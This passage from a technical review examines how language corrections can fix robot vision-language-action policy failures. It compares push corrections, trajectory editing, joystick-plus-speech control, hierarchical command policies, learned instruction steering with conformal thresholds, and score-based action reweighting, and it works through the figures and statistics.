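where a(t, d) is the policy's own output and the sum covers all the corrections to that dimension. The function φ_k(t) spreads a correction over its window. It rises in a straight line from 0 at the start to 1 in the middle, falls back to 0 at the end, and is 0 at all other times. The arm therefore speeds up and slows down smoothly, without a jolt.

The correction "down little, 2.0–2.3s" rescued a failed attempt to pick up a bowl from a cabinet. Suppose the arm carries out 20 actions a second, an action of 1 moves the hand one centimetre, and the language model outputs 0.4 for "little", so that w = −0.4. At intervals of a twentieth of a second, φ takes the values 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which add up to 3. The correction then moves the hand by −0.4 × 3 × 1 cm, or 1.2 centimetres downward.

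In general, the hand moves a distance equal to the strength times the distance per full action times the number of actions in the window, divided by two, so the length of the window matters as much as the size word. With the same assumptions, "slightly" with a strength of 0.4 over 0.6 seconds moves the hand 2.4 centimetres, while "more" with a strength of 0.65 over 0.3 seconds moves it 1.95 centimetres.

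The policy for Kwon and colleagues' real arm outputs joint velocities, so the system has to convert the push to joint velocities too. In the example, the peak push is 0.4 centimetres per action, or 8 centimetres a second. The system multiplies this hand velocity by J†(q), the pseudoinverse from the previous section, and adds the result to the policy's joint velocities. For the horizontal 50-centimetre segment in that section's example, the result is 0.16 radians (about nine degrees) a second. The conversion depends on the joint positions, so the system has to repeat it as the arm moves.

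### Which failures can a push repair?

A push of a centimetre or two can only help a robot that is already doing nearly the right thing. To find out how often this happens, Kwon and colleagues looked at 133 pairings of a policy with a LIBERO task outside its training, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5, and sorted the failures into four types.

| Type of failure | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
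|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Handles the wrong object after misreading the instruction | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Ignores the target object | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object, but grasps too high or pushes too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first part of the task and drops the second | 5% | 6% |

Kwon and colleagues think a push can repair only execution misalignment. The other three types make up more than three quarters of the cases. Moving the hand slightly lower doesn't help a robot that has picked up the wrong bowl, for example. A person could in principle guide the arm to the right bowl with enough pushes, but that would be controlling the robot by hand.

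The results in simulation fit this division. On 40 tasks from its training, π0.5 succeeded in 1,861 of 2,000 attempts, and corrections recovered 65 of the 139 failures, or 46.8%. On 90 other tasks, it succeeded in 122 of 450 attempts, and corrections recovered 33 of the 328 failures, or 10.1%. Most of those 328 failures were not the type that corrections can repair. If 22% of 60 tasks were repairable, about 13 tasks at five attempts each would account for at most about 65 repairable failures. By that estimate, corrections fixed at least half of the failures they could have been expected to fix.

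The overall success rates rose to 96.3% and 34.4%. Kwon and colleagues calculated these figures by adding the recoveries to the original successes, without subtracting any attempts that a correction might have spoiled. On one task with a microwave, the push did more harm than good.

The real-robot results are stronger, and they differ between two versions of the paper. In *Training-Free Action Correction for VLA Model Failures via Language Feedback*, π0.5 moved objects to a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts before the researchers shifted the robot's base, and in 2 of 20 afterward. With a single correction, it succeeded in 19 of 20. The correction worked in all ten attempts with the object in its original place, all five with the object somewhere else, and four of five with a different object in a different place. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* reports successes out of 30 attempts. Corrections raised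 them from 10 to 30 in two comparisons and from 2 to 24 in a third, but two tasks stayed at 0.

Shifting the base is a nearly ideal case for this method because it makes a competent policy miss in much the same way every time. The case is also practical, since wear, a bumped camera or a new table might have similar effects.

### Would trying again have worked just as well?

Kwon and colleagues compare their corrections with the original failures, which by definition have a recovery rate of zero. They do not report how many of those attempts would have succeeded if the robot had just tried again. This matters because policies such as π0.5 generate each movement from random noise, so a second attempt from the same position can turn out differently. *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that the same noise tends to shift a policy's movements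 in a similar direction across tasks, and that this can affect a whole rollout. A robot that reached too high with one draw of noise might reach lower with the next. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a plain retry with a new seed succeeded after 28.2% of failures.

The omission is most serious for the tasks that π0.5 had trained on. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, the policy succeeded in 86.8% of attempts. If its failures there were due to chance alone, a plain retry would recover about 87% of them, far more than the 46.8% that corrections recovered across the four suites. Chance is surely not the whole explanation, since some tasks and starting positions are harder than others, but without a comparison with plain retries, nobody can tell how much of the 46.8% is due to the language corrections.

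Retries are a much less plausible explanation on tasks where the policy always failed. π0.5 failed all five attempts to put a black bowl on a plate, but succeeded in all five with one correction. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the probability of five failures followed by five successes would be (1 − p)⁵p⁵, which is never more than 1 in 1,024. This is one favourable task out of many, so the true odds are less extreme. The shifted robot also improved from 2 to 19 successes out of 20, and luck is very unlikely to explain both results.

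In another comparison, Kwon and colleagues had a vision-language model, GPT-5 mini, write the corrections. The model was given the video of a failure, estimated how far off the hand was, and adjusted its push if the hand then went too far or not far enough. It recovered no failures, either in simulation or on the real robot. The person was therefore essential in these tests, presumably because they could judge a small distance and the right moment from a video.

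But GPT-5 mini is a small model that was not trained for this job, and stronger or more specialised models may do better. *FPC-VLA* (2025) adds a supervisor trained to predict and correct failures. A program generated the supervisor's large training dataset from existing robot recordings, without human labels. *FPC-VLA* reports better results than earlier policies on two simulated benchmarks, though part of the improvement may come from another component, which blends each new action with the policy's recent ones.

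### Editing a path before the robot moves

Another group of systems applies the sentence to a complete path before the robot sets off. In *Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands* (2022), users significantly preferred this to guiding the arm by hand or programming a cost function. *LATTE* (Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to three dimensions and speed. A path is a list of waypoints (x, y, z, v), each a position in space with a speed. An ordinary planner produces the list, and a neural network changes it to fit a sentence such as "Go slower when next to the fragile glasses". The network learned from 70,000 artificial examples in which a program bent random paths to fit template sentences. Once the network returns the new list, the system shifts each waypoint step by step towards its new position and stops moving it if the next step would take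 it into a forbidden area.

*ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) does not need this training. The system compares the sentence with descriptions of a fixed set of changes. Six are directions, such as up or left, and each object in the scene adds two more, which move the path closer to it or further away. A hand-written rule then bends the path. If no description matches with a confidence of at least 0.6, the system treats the sentence as unclear and alerts the user instead of choosing one. RE-MOVE, by contrast, prompts the user when the scene is unfamiliar. Users rated ExTraCT's paths above LATTE's in about 80% of cases.

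The fixed set limits what people can ask for. *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead has a large language model write a short program that edits the waypoints, which allows requests like "Go left by 0.2" or "Move in a spiral". A second language model explains the program to the user, who can then ask for changes. In 690 evaluations by 30 people, half of them roboticists, raters judged 81.4% of the edited paths correct or nearly so, and OVITA beat both LATTE and ExTraCT. It took about 12.3 seconds per edit, compared with 3.2 for LATTE and 0.4 for ExTraCT. It also sometimes misread vague words such as "very", so a more capable language model does not remove the problem of working out how large a change the user wants.

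These figures don't apply directly to correcting a trained policy, because a planner produces the whole path before the robot moves. The system can show the path to the user, test it for collisions and wait 12 seconds for the next version. If an edit lowers a waypoint by three centimetres, the robot's hand goes three centimetres lower, because nothing else controls its position.

A policy that keeps observing the scene has no such path, and it may undo the change. In a simple model, each action moves the hand a fifth of the remaining distance towards a height h, so the action is 0.2(h − x), where x is the current height. If h is three centimetres too high, a steady downward push of 0.6 centimetres per action brings the hand to rest at the right height, where the push exactly cancels the policy's upward action. Once the push stops, the distance between the hand and h shrinks by a fifth with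 every action. After ten actions, or half a second, the hand has drifted back up by about 2.7 of the three centimetres.

In this model, a push helps only if something happens while the hand is low, such as the gripper closing on the handle, or if the push brings the robot into a situation the policy handles better, as the half-second push at the stuck drawer seems to have done. This is why the times in CorrectVLA's sentences matter so much. Action chunks weaken the effect, because a policy that executes 50 actions before it looks again can't react to the push until the chunk is over. Real policies will fall between the simple model and a fixed path, depending on how often they look and how strongly they respond.

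A system could avoid the conflict by overwriting the policy's actions completely, but then the robot would also lose its reactions to what it sees. *Retrieve in Time, Correct in Frequency* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and presents a method that corrects a frozen policy with actions from earlier successful rollouts, not with words. The method splits each action chunk into slow and fast components, as an equaliser separates bass from treble. It moves the slow part of the arm's motion a limited amount towards the stored example and leaves the quick adjustments and the gripper's timing to the policy. The calculation takes about 11 milliseconds per chunk on an ordinary processor. The same split might suit spoken corrections, since "further down" describes only a slow change.

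### Letting a person supply the amount

All these systems have to guess a distance from words that don't specify one. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) let the user control the distance. The user of their system, LILAC, talks to the robot while operating a joystick, and the words determine the directions in which the joystick moves the arm.

LILAC addresses a problem in assistive robotics. Somebody in a wheelchair may have a joystick with two axes, but the robot arm's hand has six, three for position and three for rotation. Users normally control two at a time and switch between pairs, which is slow and tiring. LILAC computes the arm's action as a = Bz, where z holds the two joystick readings and B is a matrix with six rows and two columns. Each column is a direction of hand movement that can combine several axes. After the instruction "pick up the book and insert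 it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick down brings the hand to the book. If the book then arrives at the shelf at a slight angle, the user says "tilt down a little bit". A network computes a new B, and pressing left now rotates the hand. The user presses until the book is level, so the system doesn't have to calculate how much "a little bit" is.

A small network with 188,000 parameters produces B from the sentence and the state of the scene. It learned from 50 demonstrations of five tasks, plus short demonstrated corrections that took less than two hours to collect. To save data, Cui and colleagues used GPT-3 to classify each sentence by whether it depends on the scene. The network uses the positions of the objects only for sentences that do, such as "towards the blue marker". It ignores them for "to the left", so one demonstration of that correction is enough for every situation.

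Twelve university students, four of whom had operated a robot remotely before, tried the system on a real arm. Each attempted three of the five tasks, twice with each of three methods: LILAC; LILA, which uses the same kind of joystick control but takes a single instruction at the start and no corrections; and a policy that learned from the same demonstrations by imitation and worked alone. Cui and colleagues scored reaching the object, grasping it, moving it to its destination and completing the task. LILAC had the highest success rate at all four stages, and its lead was statistically significant at every stage except reaching. Participants also significantly preferred it on six of seven survey measures, including ease of use.

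The comparison with LILA is good evidence that corrections during the task help, because the two systems are otherwise nearly identical. The comparison with the independent policy is less informative, since 50 demonstrations are very few for a robot that has to work alone. The study also lacks a condition in which people drive the arm with an ordinary joystick and switch axes by hand. That condition would have been useful because some participants abandoned the movements LILAC had learned for the task and completed most of it with simple corrections, one axis at a time. They were using speech to switch axes, which a button might have done just as well.

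LILAC also requires more of the person than the other designs. RE-MOVE needs somebody only when it requests feedback, and CorrectVLA needs one sentence per task, but a LILAC arm moves only while somebody holds the joystick. The joystick controls how far and when the arm moves, but some of the ambiguity of language remains. Participants disagreed with the system about "rotate" and "tilt", which they sometimes meant from their own point of view and not the robot's. The network also interprets each sentence independently of the previous one, so if the arm turns the wrong way, the user cannot say "no, the other way", but can press a button to cancel the last correction.

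## Can the policy simply be given a different instruction?

A VLA already takes a sentence as input, so the simplest correction is to replace that sentence. In the policy π(a | o, ℓ), only the instruction ℓ changes. The policy interprets "further down" itself, so no separate program has to convert it into centimetres. The policy is also less likely to drift back than after a push, because it keeps receiving the new sentence for as long as the person wants.

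Giving the policy a different instruction only works if it connects the new sentence with the right movement. The VLAs that Park and colleagues tested hardly did this without extra training. To address this, some researchers train a policy on short commands in advance, so that later corrections take a form it already knows. Others leave the trained policy unchanged and search for sentences that happen to work on it.

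### Interrupting a two-level robot

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes YAY Robot, a two-level system for a pair of robot arms. The upper policy receives camera images from the last few seconds and picks a short command, such as "pick up the sponge". The lower policy receives the command, the current images and the joint positions, and outputs joint movements.

Both policies learned by imitation from the same recordings. An operator spoke each command into a microphone and then carried it out by remote control, so each segment of movement, a few seconds long, has a matching command. The recordings for one task, packing a bag, contain 41,517 of these segments and 1,054 different commands.

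Many of the commands are corrections. Operators made mistakes while recording, said something like "move the left arm higher", and recovered. Shi and colleagues also ran early versions of the robot, noted what they wished they could tell it, and recorded demonstrations of those corrections. Operators pressed one foot pedal before an ordinary instruction and another before a correction. The researchers could then discard the segment just before each correction, which usually contained the mistake, so the policy would not learn it.

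When the robot works alone, the upper policy issues a command every four seconds. A person who sees a problem says "stop" and then, for example, "move to the left". The system gives this sentence to the lower policy in place of the upper policy's command:

- during an intervention, the action comes from π_L(a | o, ℓ_user);
- at all other times, it comes from π_L(a | o, ℓ_upper).

The lower policy π_L stays frozen throughout. The system stores each spoken correction with the camera images from that moment and from the two seconds before, to allow for the person's reaction time. It does not need a record of how the arms moved. After each round of trials, the researchers fine-tuned the upper policy on the original recordings plus the stored corrections, so that it would learn to issue the same sentences by itself in similar scenes. They did this two or three times per task. The number of corrections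 was between 4% and 11% of the number of segments in the original recordings.

The paper's introduction describes the improvement as "from 15% to 50%" with live corrections, and from 15% to 45% after fine-tuning. The detailed results suggest that these figures are the smallest and largest gains, in percentage points, across the stages of three tasks, rather than success rates before and after, since no stage started at 15%. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials for each evaluation.

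| Task | Success before corrections, by stage (%) | Gain with live corrections (points) | Gain after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack three items into a small bag | 65, 20, 0 | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Fill a bag with three trail-mix ingredients | 55, 35, 20 | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Pick up a plate and sponge, then wipe off sweets | 85, 60 | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

In 20 trials, a gain of 15 points is about three more successes and could easily be luck, but a gain of 50 points is ten more and is unlikely to be luck. The fine-tuned robot also worked without human help, so its gains cannot come from a person stepping in at the right moment.

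Fine-tuning mostly taught the upper policy when to use commands that were already in its data. The upper policy rarely issued corrections before fine-tuning, but afterwards it would issue "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag, or "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp. Even when a person chose the commands, the robot was far from perfect and did only slightly better than the fine-tuned version did alone. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from improving the lower policy. If the lower policy moves left as told but then fumbles the grasp, there may be no better command to give it.

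### A vocabulary made from movements

Narrating every few seconds of a recording takes a lot of work. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to write the sentences. At each moment, the program takes the robot's movement, ignores the small components and lists the others in order of size. If the arm is moving mainly forward while the gripper starts to close, the label is "move arm forward and close gripper". The movement has nine dimensions: three for position, three for rotation, two for the robot's wheeled base and one for the gripper. Their combinations produce more than 2,500 phrases. Belkhale and colleagues preferred this to human labels because people often misjudged the direction of movement from the camera's angle.

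A single large model handles both levels. It first predicts a phrase from the image and the task, then predicts an action from the image, the task and the phrase. A person can correct the model by typing a different phrase or pressing a key for a common one. The new phrase stays in effect until the person changes it or returns control to the model.

A phrase such as "move arm forward" has no fixed distance or exact direction. With a napkin dispenser in front of it, the robot moved forward and tilted its hand towards the napkin. When it was putting a bowl under a cereal dispenser, the same phrase made it angle downward and rotate the gripper to avoid a collision. The policy therefore uses the scene to set the amount of movement, which CorrectVLA's language model has to guess. But the person cannot override a bad choice of amount. If the arm overshoots the bowl after "move arm left", the person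 can only send it back and try again.

Belkhale and colleagues tested the system on eight tasks, with ten trials each. It succeeded in 40% of trials on its own and in nearly all of them when a person corrected its phrases. They then collected 30 corrected episodes per task, kept only the successful ones, and trained the model further on the phrases, which raised its unaided success rate to 63%. Performance fell on one task, in which the robot usually grasped a packet of oatmeal correctly but then kept predicting "close gripper" instead of lifting it.

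Belkhale and colleagues also trained an older policy, RT-2, on the same number of episodes in which a person corrected the robot by remote control. Its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. They suspect that the person's movements were too unlike the policy's own, whereas corrections by phrase leave the movement to the policy. The comparison involves two different policies and one round of training, so it is weak evidence that words are better than demonstrations in general. It does suggest that a few dozen corrections help more when the model only has to learn which phrase to choose.

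RT-H also has a limited vocabulary. Shi and colleagues point out that it accepts only spatial movements, while a user of their system can say "use the sponge to open the bag wider". To approximate this in RT-H, the person would have to work out a series of separate movements.

### Policies that accept many kinds of command

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, combined both kinds of vocabulary and added others. They started with Bridge, a collection of recordings from a real robot arm, which came with about 38,000 descriptions of tasks. Existing vision and language models divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and wrote nearly two million commands for them. The commands come in six styles:

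- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot";
- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot";
- movements, such as "move left";
- paths for the gripper, given as a list of positions in the camera image;
- points, such as "grasp the object at [x, y]";
- mixtures of these.

Points help identify which bowl the speaker means. The user clicks on the bowl in the camera image, and the software inserts the bowl's coordinates into the sentence, so the policy doesn't have to interpret "middle" or recognise the object's name.

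To find out what the policy could do with good commands, Chen and colleagues replaced the upper policy with a person. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands so that they couldn't control the arm directly. The robot succeeded in nearly 100% of trials. When the person could use only one style of command, whole-task instructions did worst. Movements did best overall, but points and paths worked best for objects that were not in the training data.

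As in RT-H, the policy interpreted movement instructions according to the scene. "Move left" usually made it go left and down towards an object when its gripper was empty, while it might go left and up towards a container when it was holding something. This usually helps, but if there are two objects on the left, the policy may move towards the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the person with a model. A fine-tuned vision-language model that reasoned before each command raised the success rate to 84.6%, from 50.5% for an ordinary version of OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations. With π0.5 as the lower policy, the figures were 83.7% and 61.3%. In a separate test on longer tasks, they used Google's Gemini 3.0 without extra training. The robot completed an average of 84% of the steps when Gemini could use several styles of command, and 64% when it could use only subtasks.

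One attempt with subtasks shows why the range of styles matters. Gemini commanded the robot to grasp a screw, but the robot picked up a piece of corn. When commanded to release the corn and grasp the screw, it picked up the corn again, and on the third try it took a mushroom. Gemini detected the mistake each time but had no command that would fix it. With movements available, it could have sent the hand up and to the left, where the screw was. In 2024, Shi and colleagues had tried an earlier general model, GPT-4V, as their upper policy, and it failed for a different reason, commanding the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table.

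Developers now advertise this ability. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from Physical Intelligence as "steerable", and Jeong and colleagues class the model with the two-level systems. However, the policy has to be trained for this flexibility before the first correction, and that training requires varied recordings. Chen and colleagues say that their approach would be hard to apply to LIBERO, where the demonstrations of each task are nearly identical.

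Other researchers have trained agents to take comments on their behaviour as input, as well as commands. *Is Feedback All You Need?* (McCallum, Taylor-Davies et al., 2023) used BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds with written goals, and added a program that generates feedback on the agent's moves. The agent was a Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the history so far and a target total reward. Training with feedback improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks, even when it received no feedback during the test. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He et al., 2024) combined comments on past actions with advice about future ones and varied the wording. Agents trained on this richer language generalised better and adapted faster to new tasks on four simulated benchmarks. These results support training on varied feedback, but the settings are much simpler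 than a robot arm's.

### Searching for sentences that work

Few users could retrain a VLA on two million commands. Jeong and colleagues keep the VLA frozen and train a smaller model, the language policy, to give it better instructions.

They treat this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the actions are sentences. The state consists of the camera images, the robot's joint readings and the original task. The language policy outputs a sentence ℓ_t, the VLA turns it into a few movements, the robot makes them, and the cameras provide new images. As far as the language policy is concerned, the VLA is part of the environment, like the table and the objects on it. The reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it does not. The value of a sequence of sentences is its improvement over the original instruction:

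Δ = P(success with the sequence) − P(success with the original instruction throughout).

Trying every possible sentence would take too long, so the search starts from descriptions of what the robot already does. Jeong and colleagues recorded 50 videos of the VLA attempting each task. A vision-language model divided each task into steps and labelled the frames, for example with "pick up the green cube". The language policy, a four-billion-parameter model, learned to produce these descriptions from the images and the task.

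Next, a larger model, GPT-5.4, writes 16 variations of the whole sequence of steps, changing the verbs, the names for the objects, or both. The VLA tries them all. In simulation, each variation gets 25 rollouts, and the best eight get 75 more. The language policy then trains on 50 successful rollouts of the winning sequence.

This makes 16 × 25 + 8 × 75 = 1,000 rollouts per task in simulation. On the real arm, the total was 16 × 10 + 8 × 20 = 320 per task. Jeong and colleagues report that their method needed only ten successful rollouts per task to match a VLA fine-tuned directly on 50, but this appears to count only the rollouts used for training, not those used in the search.

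Steering with sentences can also make a policy perform worse, especially in scenes unlike those used in the search. Jeong and colleagues therefore added an improvement head, a small network that predicts Δ from the first camera images and the task. If the prediction is too low, the system gives the VLA the original instruction for the whole episode.

### How high should the threshold be?

The improvement head makes mistakes, particularly in unfamiliar scenes, so Jeong and colleagues steer only when the predicted improvement reaches a threshold above zero. They set this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. They test the system in a set of new situations, called the calibration set, and look at the improvement the head predicted in cases where steering lowered the measured success rate.

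Suppose there are nine harmful cases, with these scores in ascending order:

−0.30, −0.22, −0.15, −0.10, −0.04, 0.01, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20.

With a threshold of 0, the system would have steered in four of the nine. Suppose the designers want it to steer in at most 20% of harmful cases, so α = 0.2. With m harmful scores, the threshold is the score at position

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth score is 0.12. The system steers only if the predicted improvement is at least 0.12.

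The formula holds because nine scores divide the number line into ten intervals, and a new harmful case from the same source as the old ones is equally likely to score in any of them (leaving aside exact ties). Only two of the intervals lie above 0.12, so the chance of steering is two in ten.

This holds even if the improvement head is inaccurate, but the system then misses many cases in which steering would help. Suppose five such cases have scores of 0.03, 0.10, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.40. A threshold of 0 lets the system help in all five, but raising it to 0.12 leaves only three.

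A stricter limit also needs more data. For α = 0.1, k is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.20. For α = 0.05, k is 10, but there is no tenth score, so the system never steers. Steering under that limit would require at least 19 harmful cases.

The guarantee limits the share of harmful cases in which the system steers, but most of its interventions can still be harmful. If steering would do harm in 100 situations and help in ten, a system with α = 0.1 might steer in ten of the harmful situations and seven of the helpful ones. That would satisfy the guarantee, even though ten of the 17 interventions did harm. The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the calibration set, and those in a user's kitchen may not.

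### Did the sentences help?

In simulation, Jeong and colleagues trained the language policy in LIBERO scenes with a changed background and camera position, then tested it in those scenes and three other kinds. The table below gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten tasks with five wordings each. The last column uses α = 0.1.

| Scenes | Original instruction | VLA fine-tuned directly | Steering, threshold 0 | Steering, conformal threshold |
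|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed background and camera (training) | 51.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| The same, plus new objects | 46.7 | 50.7 | 55.0 | 54.2 |
| Standard LIBERO | 92.4 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| Standard LIBERO, plus new objects | 89.8 | 82.6 | 88.5 | 90.9 |

Direct fine-tuning improved performance in the changed scenes but reduced it in the standard ones, where the VLA was already good. Steering with the conformal threshold improved performance in all four.

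The original instruction averaged 70.0% across the four kinds of scene. Steering in every episode raised the average only to 70.9%. The average rose to 75.0% when the system did not steer in episodes where the predicted improvement was negative, and to 76.0% when it used the conformal threshold. Most of the average gain therefore came from choosing when to keep the original instruction, which the system did in 58% of episodes with the conformal threshold.

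The gains were larger on a real robot arm than in simulation. On the four training tasks with their original wording, the average success rate rose from 50.0% to 82.5%, with 30 trials per task. The gains in the paper's abstract, 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on hardware, are relative to the starting rates. In percentage points, they are about 12.6 and 32.5.

In simulation, the threshold reduced the share of harmful cases in which the system steered from 38.9% to 9.3%, just below the 10% limit. The system still steered in 67.8% of helpful cases, down from 70.2%. On the real arm, the harmful share fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. The published percentages fit 90 harmful episodes, which would be three combinations of task and condition with 30 trials each, so the hardware test covered little variety. The benefit is clearest in a microwave task. With a reworded instruction, the robot succeeded in 66.7%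 of trials without steering, 46.7% with a threshold of 0, and 70.0% with the conformal threshold.

The language policy could also respond to changes during a task. After the robot had put a green cube in the correct basket, a person took it out again. The robot put the cube in the wrong basket when it had only the original instruction, but with steering, the language policy issued a new sentence about the green cube and the robot returned it to the correct one. In simulation, updating the sentences during the episode led to 75.0% success, compared with 71.3% for a single rewording at the start. This slowed the system, which could update the robot's movements only 3.6 times a second instead of 14.7.

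No person gives feedback in any of these experiments. One model describes the videos, another rewrites the descriptions and a third sends sentences to the robot. The improvement head receives the first images and the task but not the sentence, so it could not predict whether a particular user's correction would help. Predicting that would require a version that also takes the user's sentence as an input, and calibration data from real users.

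### Can the policy change course halfway through?

A new instruction can only trigger skills that the policy already has. Jeong and colleagues tried 13 new combinations of familiar actions in simulation. Steering raised the success rate from 36% to 88% on one of them, putting soup and butter in a basket. But on seven of the 13, every method they tried failed every time. The policy may also ignore the instruction, as policies did in many of the tests described earlier.

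A policy that follows an instruction given at the start of an episode may fail to follow the same instruction given partway through. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues describe a robot that is on its way to close an oven when it is told to put a bowl in the sink instead. It may carry on to the oven, even though it can do both tasks separately.

*Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 71 pairs of tasks from LIBERO's Goal suite. The two tasks in each pair involve different objects. The policy began one task and received the instruction for the other after 30 steps, after 60 steps or when it had finished the first. Each policy ran 5,112 trials. All three policies succeeded nearly every time when they started the second task from its usual position. The table shows the percentage of trials in which they completed it after a switch.

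| Policy | After 30 steps | After 60 steps | After finishing the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 25.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 14.6 | 11.8 | 3.4 |

In these same scenes, Ide and colleagues found that policies usually obeyed a swapped instruction, but the researchers swapped it at the beginning. Wang and colleagues traced what happens later in the task for OpenVLA-OFT. At the starting position, the policy could act on all ten instructions in the suite. As the hand approached an object, most instructions for other objects stopped working, and in some positions only one instruction still worked. Wang and colleagues use the term "task island" for a position from which the policy cannot begin a task it normally does well.

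Near an object, the new instruction still changed how the network represented the text, but it affected the movement 10 to 100 times less than at the start of the approach. This is probably because the demonstrations of each task all begin in the same way. If no demonstration goes to the sink from in front of the oven, the policy has no example of that movement to follow, and it can predict what usually comes next from the images alone.

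If that is right, moving the hand back to a familiar position should restore the skill. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation by placing OpenVLA-OFT's hand where demonstrations of the second task approach the object. The policy's success rate after a switch rose from 3.4% to 79.2%. The rate was about 94% for switches during the first task but 49% for switches after it, partly because completing the first task can change the scene.

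A method called Causeway changes the policy's activations so that the robot's hand moves back, then lets the policy continue with the new instruction. This raised the average success rates of the three policies to between 47.5% and 64.5%. For OpenVLA-OFT, an ordinary controller that moved the hand back along a manually designed path did better, at 73.7% compared with Causeway's 64.5%. On a real arm, when the hand was about to grasp something, π0.5 followed a new instruction in 14.3% of 35 trials without Causeway and 94.3% with it.

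These results matter for spoken corrections, which nearly always come partway through a task. But they may understate how well policies follow short corrections, because Wang and colleagues switched between whole tasks. In the recordings for YAY Robot and RT-H, commands such as "move to the left" occur at many points, so the policies had examples of obeying them from many positions. Abandoning one task for another is harder, and the training data may have to include instructions that change partway through a task. *SwitchVLA* (2025) takes this approach, training a policy to continue its current task, back out of it or move on to the new one, depending on how far it has got.

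## Can the sentence select among the things the policy would already do?

A separate program can also use the correction to choose among the movements that the policy proposes after reading its instruction. π0.5 and similar policies start from random noise, so their proposals for the same scene differ, and some reach slightly lower than others. If the correction is "further down", the program can pick the lowest. As with an added push, the policy doesn't need to understand "down", but here the arm still makes a movement that the policy generated, with the coordination it learned from demonstrations.

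### Reweighting the base policy

Suppose a score S(a) measures how well movement a fits the correction. For "further down", the score could be how many centimetres lower than usual the hand ends up. The system has to seek a high score while staying close to the base policy π, which has learned what workable movements look like. Maximizing the score alone would send the hand into the table.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π′‖π) = Σ π′(a) log(π′(a)/π(a)). It is 0 when the new policy π′ is identical to π, and it grows as π′ favours movements that π rarely makes. The system then looks for the π′ that maximises

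Σ π′(a) S(a) − β KL(π′‖π),

where β, the temperature, sets the cost of departing from the base policy. To find the answer, define

π*(a) = π(a) exp(S(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π(a) exp(S(a)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise then equals β log Z − β KL(π′‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π′, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so π′ = π* maximises it. The new probability of a movement is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(score/temperature).

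Here is an example with three possible movements and a temperature of 0.5.

| Movement | Base probability | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual height | 0.70 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 1 cm lower | 0.25 | 1 | 7.4 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 cm lower | 0.05 | 2 | 54.6 | 2.73 | 0.52 |

The movement that was rarest becomes the most likely. At a temperature of 2, the new probabilities would be 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, much closer to the originals. At a temperature near 0, the system would almost always choose the lowest movement available.

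If the example also includes a movement that goes three centimetres lower, with a score of 3 and a base probability of 0, its factor is exp(6), or about 403, but multiplying that by 0 still gives 0. No score can introduce a movement outside the policy's support, whereas a push added to the actions can. This limit also helps determine how far "further down" should be, because the system only considers distances that the policy might have moved anyway.

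A movement can also be possible but too rare to find. If the policy makes it 5% of the time, ten samples have about a 40% chance of including it (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Raising that chance to 90% takes 45 samples, or about 2,300 if the policy makes the movement only once in a thousand tries.

### Ranking samples

The simplest way to apply this idea is to generate several chunks, score them and execute the best. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) states the assumption behind such methods, that the policy can generate workable actions but is bad at selecting them.

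*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) builds the score from a person's correction. The person watches a VLA, takes over by remote control when something goes wrong, and shows the robot a better movement. They also label the type of correction and explain it in their own words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The explanation clarifies which feature of the movement mattered, but it wouldn't be enough alone because it doesn't specify where the mug and plate are.

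A vision-language model turns both into a short program. It finds the relevant objects in the camera image, and other software represents each one as a set of points in three dimensions. The program computes

cost = gate × (correction + λ × task).

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 when it doesn't. The correction term measures how badly the robot is violating the correction, the task term favours progress on the task, and λ balances the two. For the mug, the gate might be 1 near the plate, and the correction term might be the mug's tilt in degrees.

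The system, not the vision-language model, sets the threshold for too much tilt, using the seconds before the person took over. If the tilt near the plate was 25, 18 and 12 degrees at three moments then, the threshold is 12. The system also checks that the program gives a higher average cost to the robot's behaviour before the takeover than to the person's movement. If the program fails, the model revises it.

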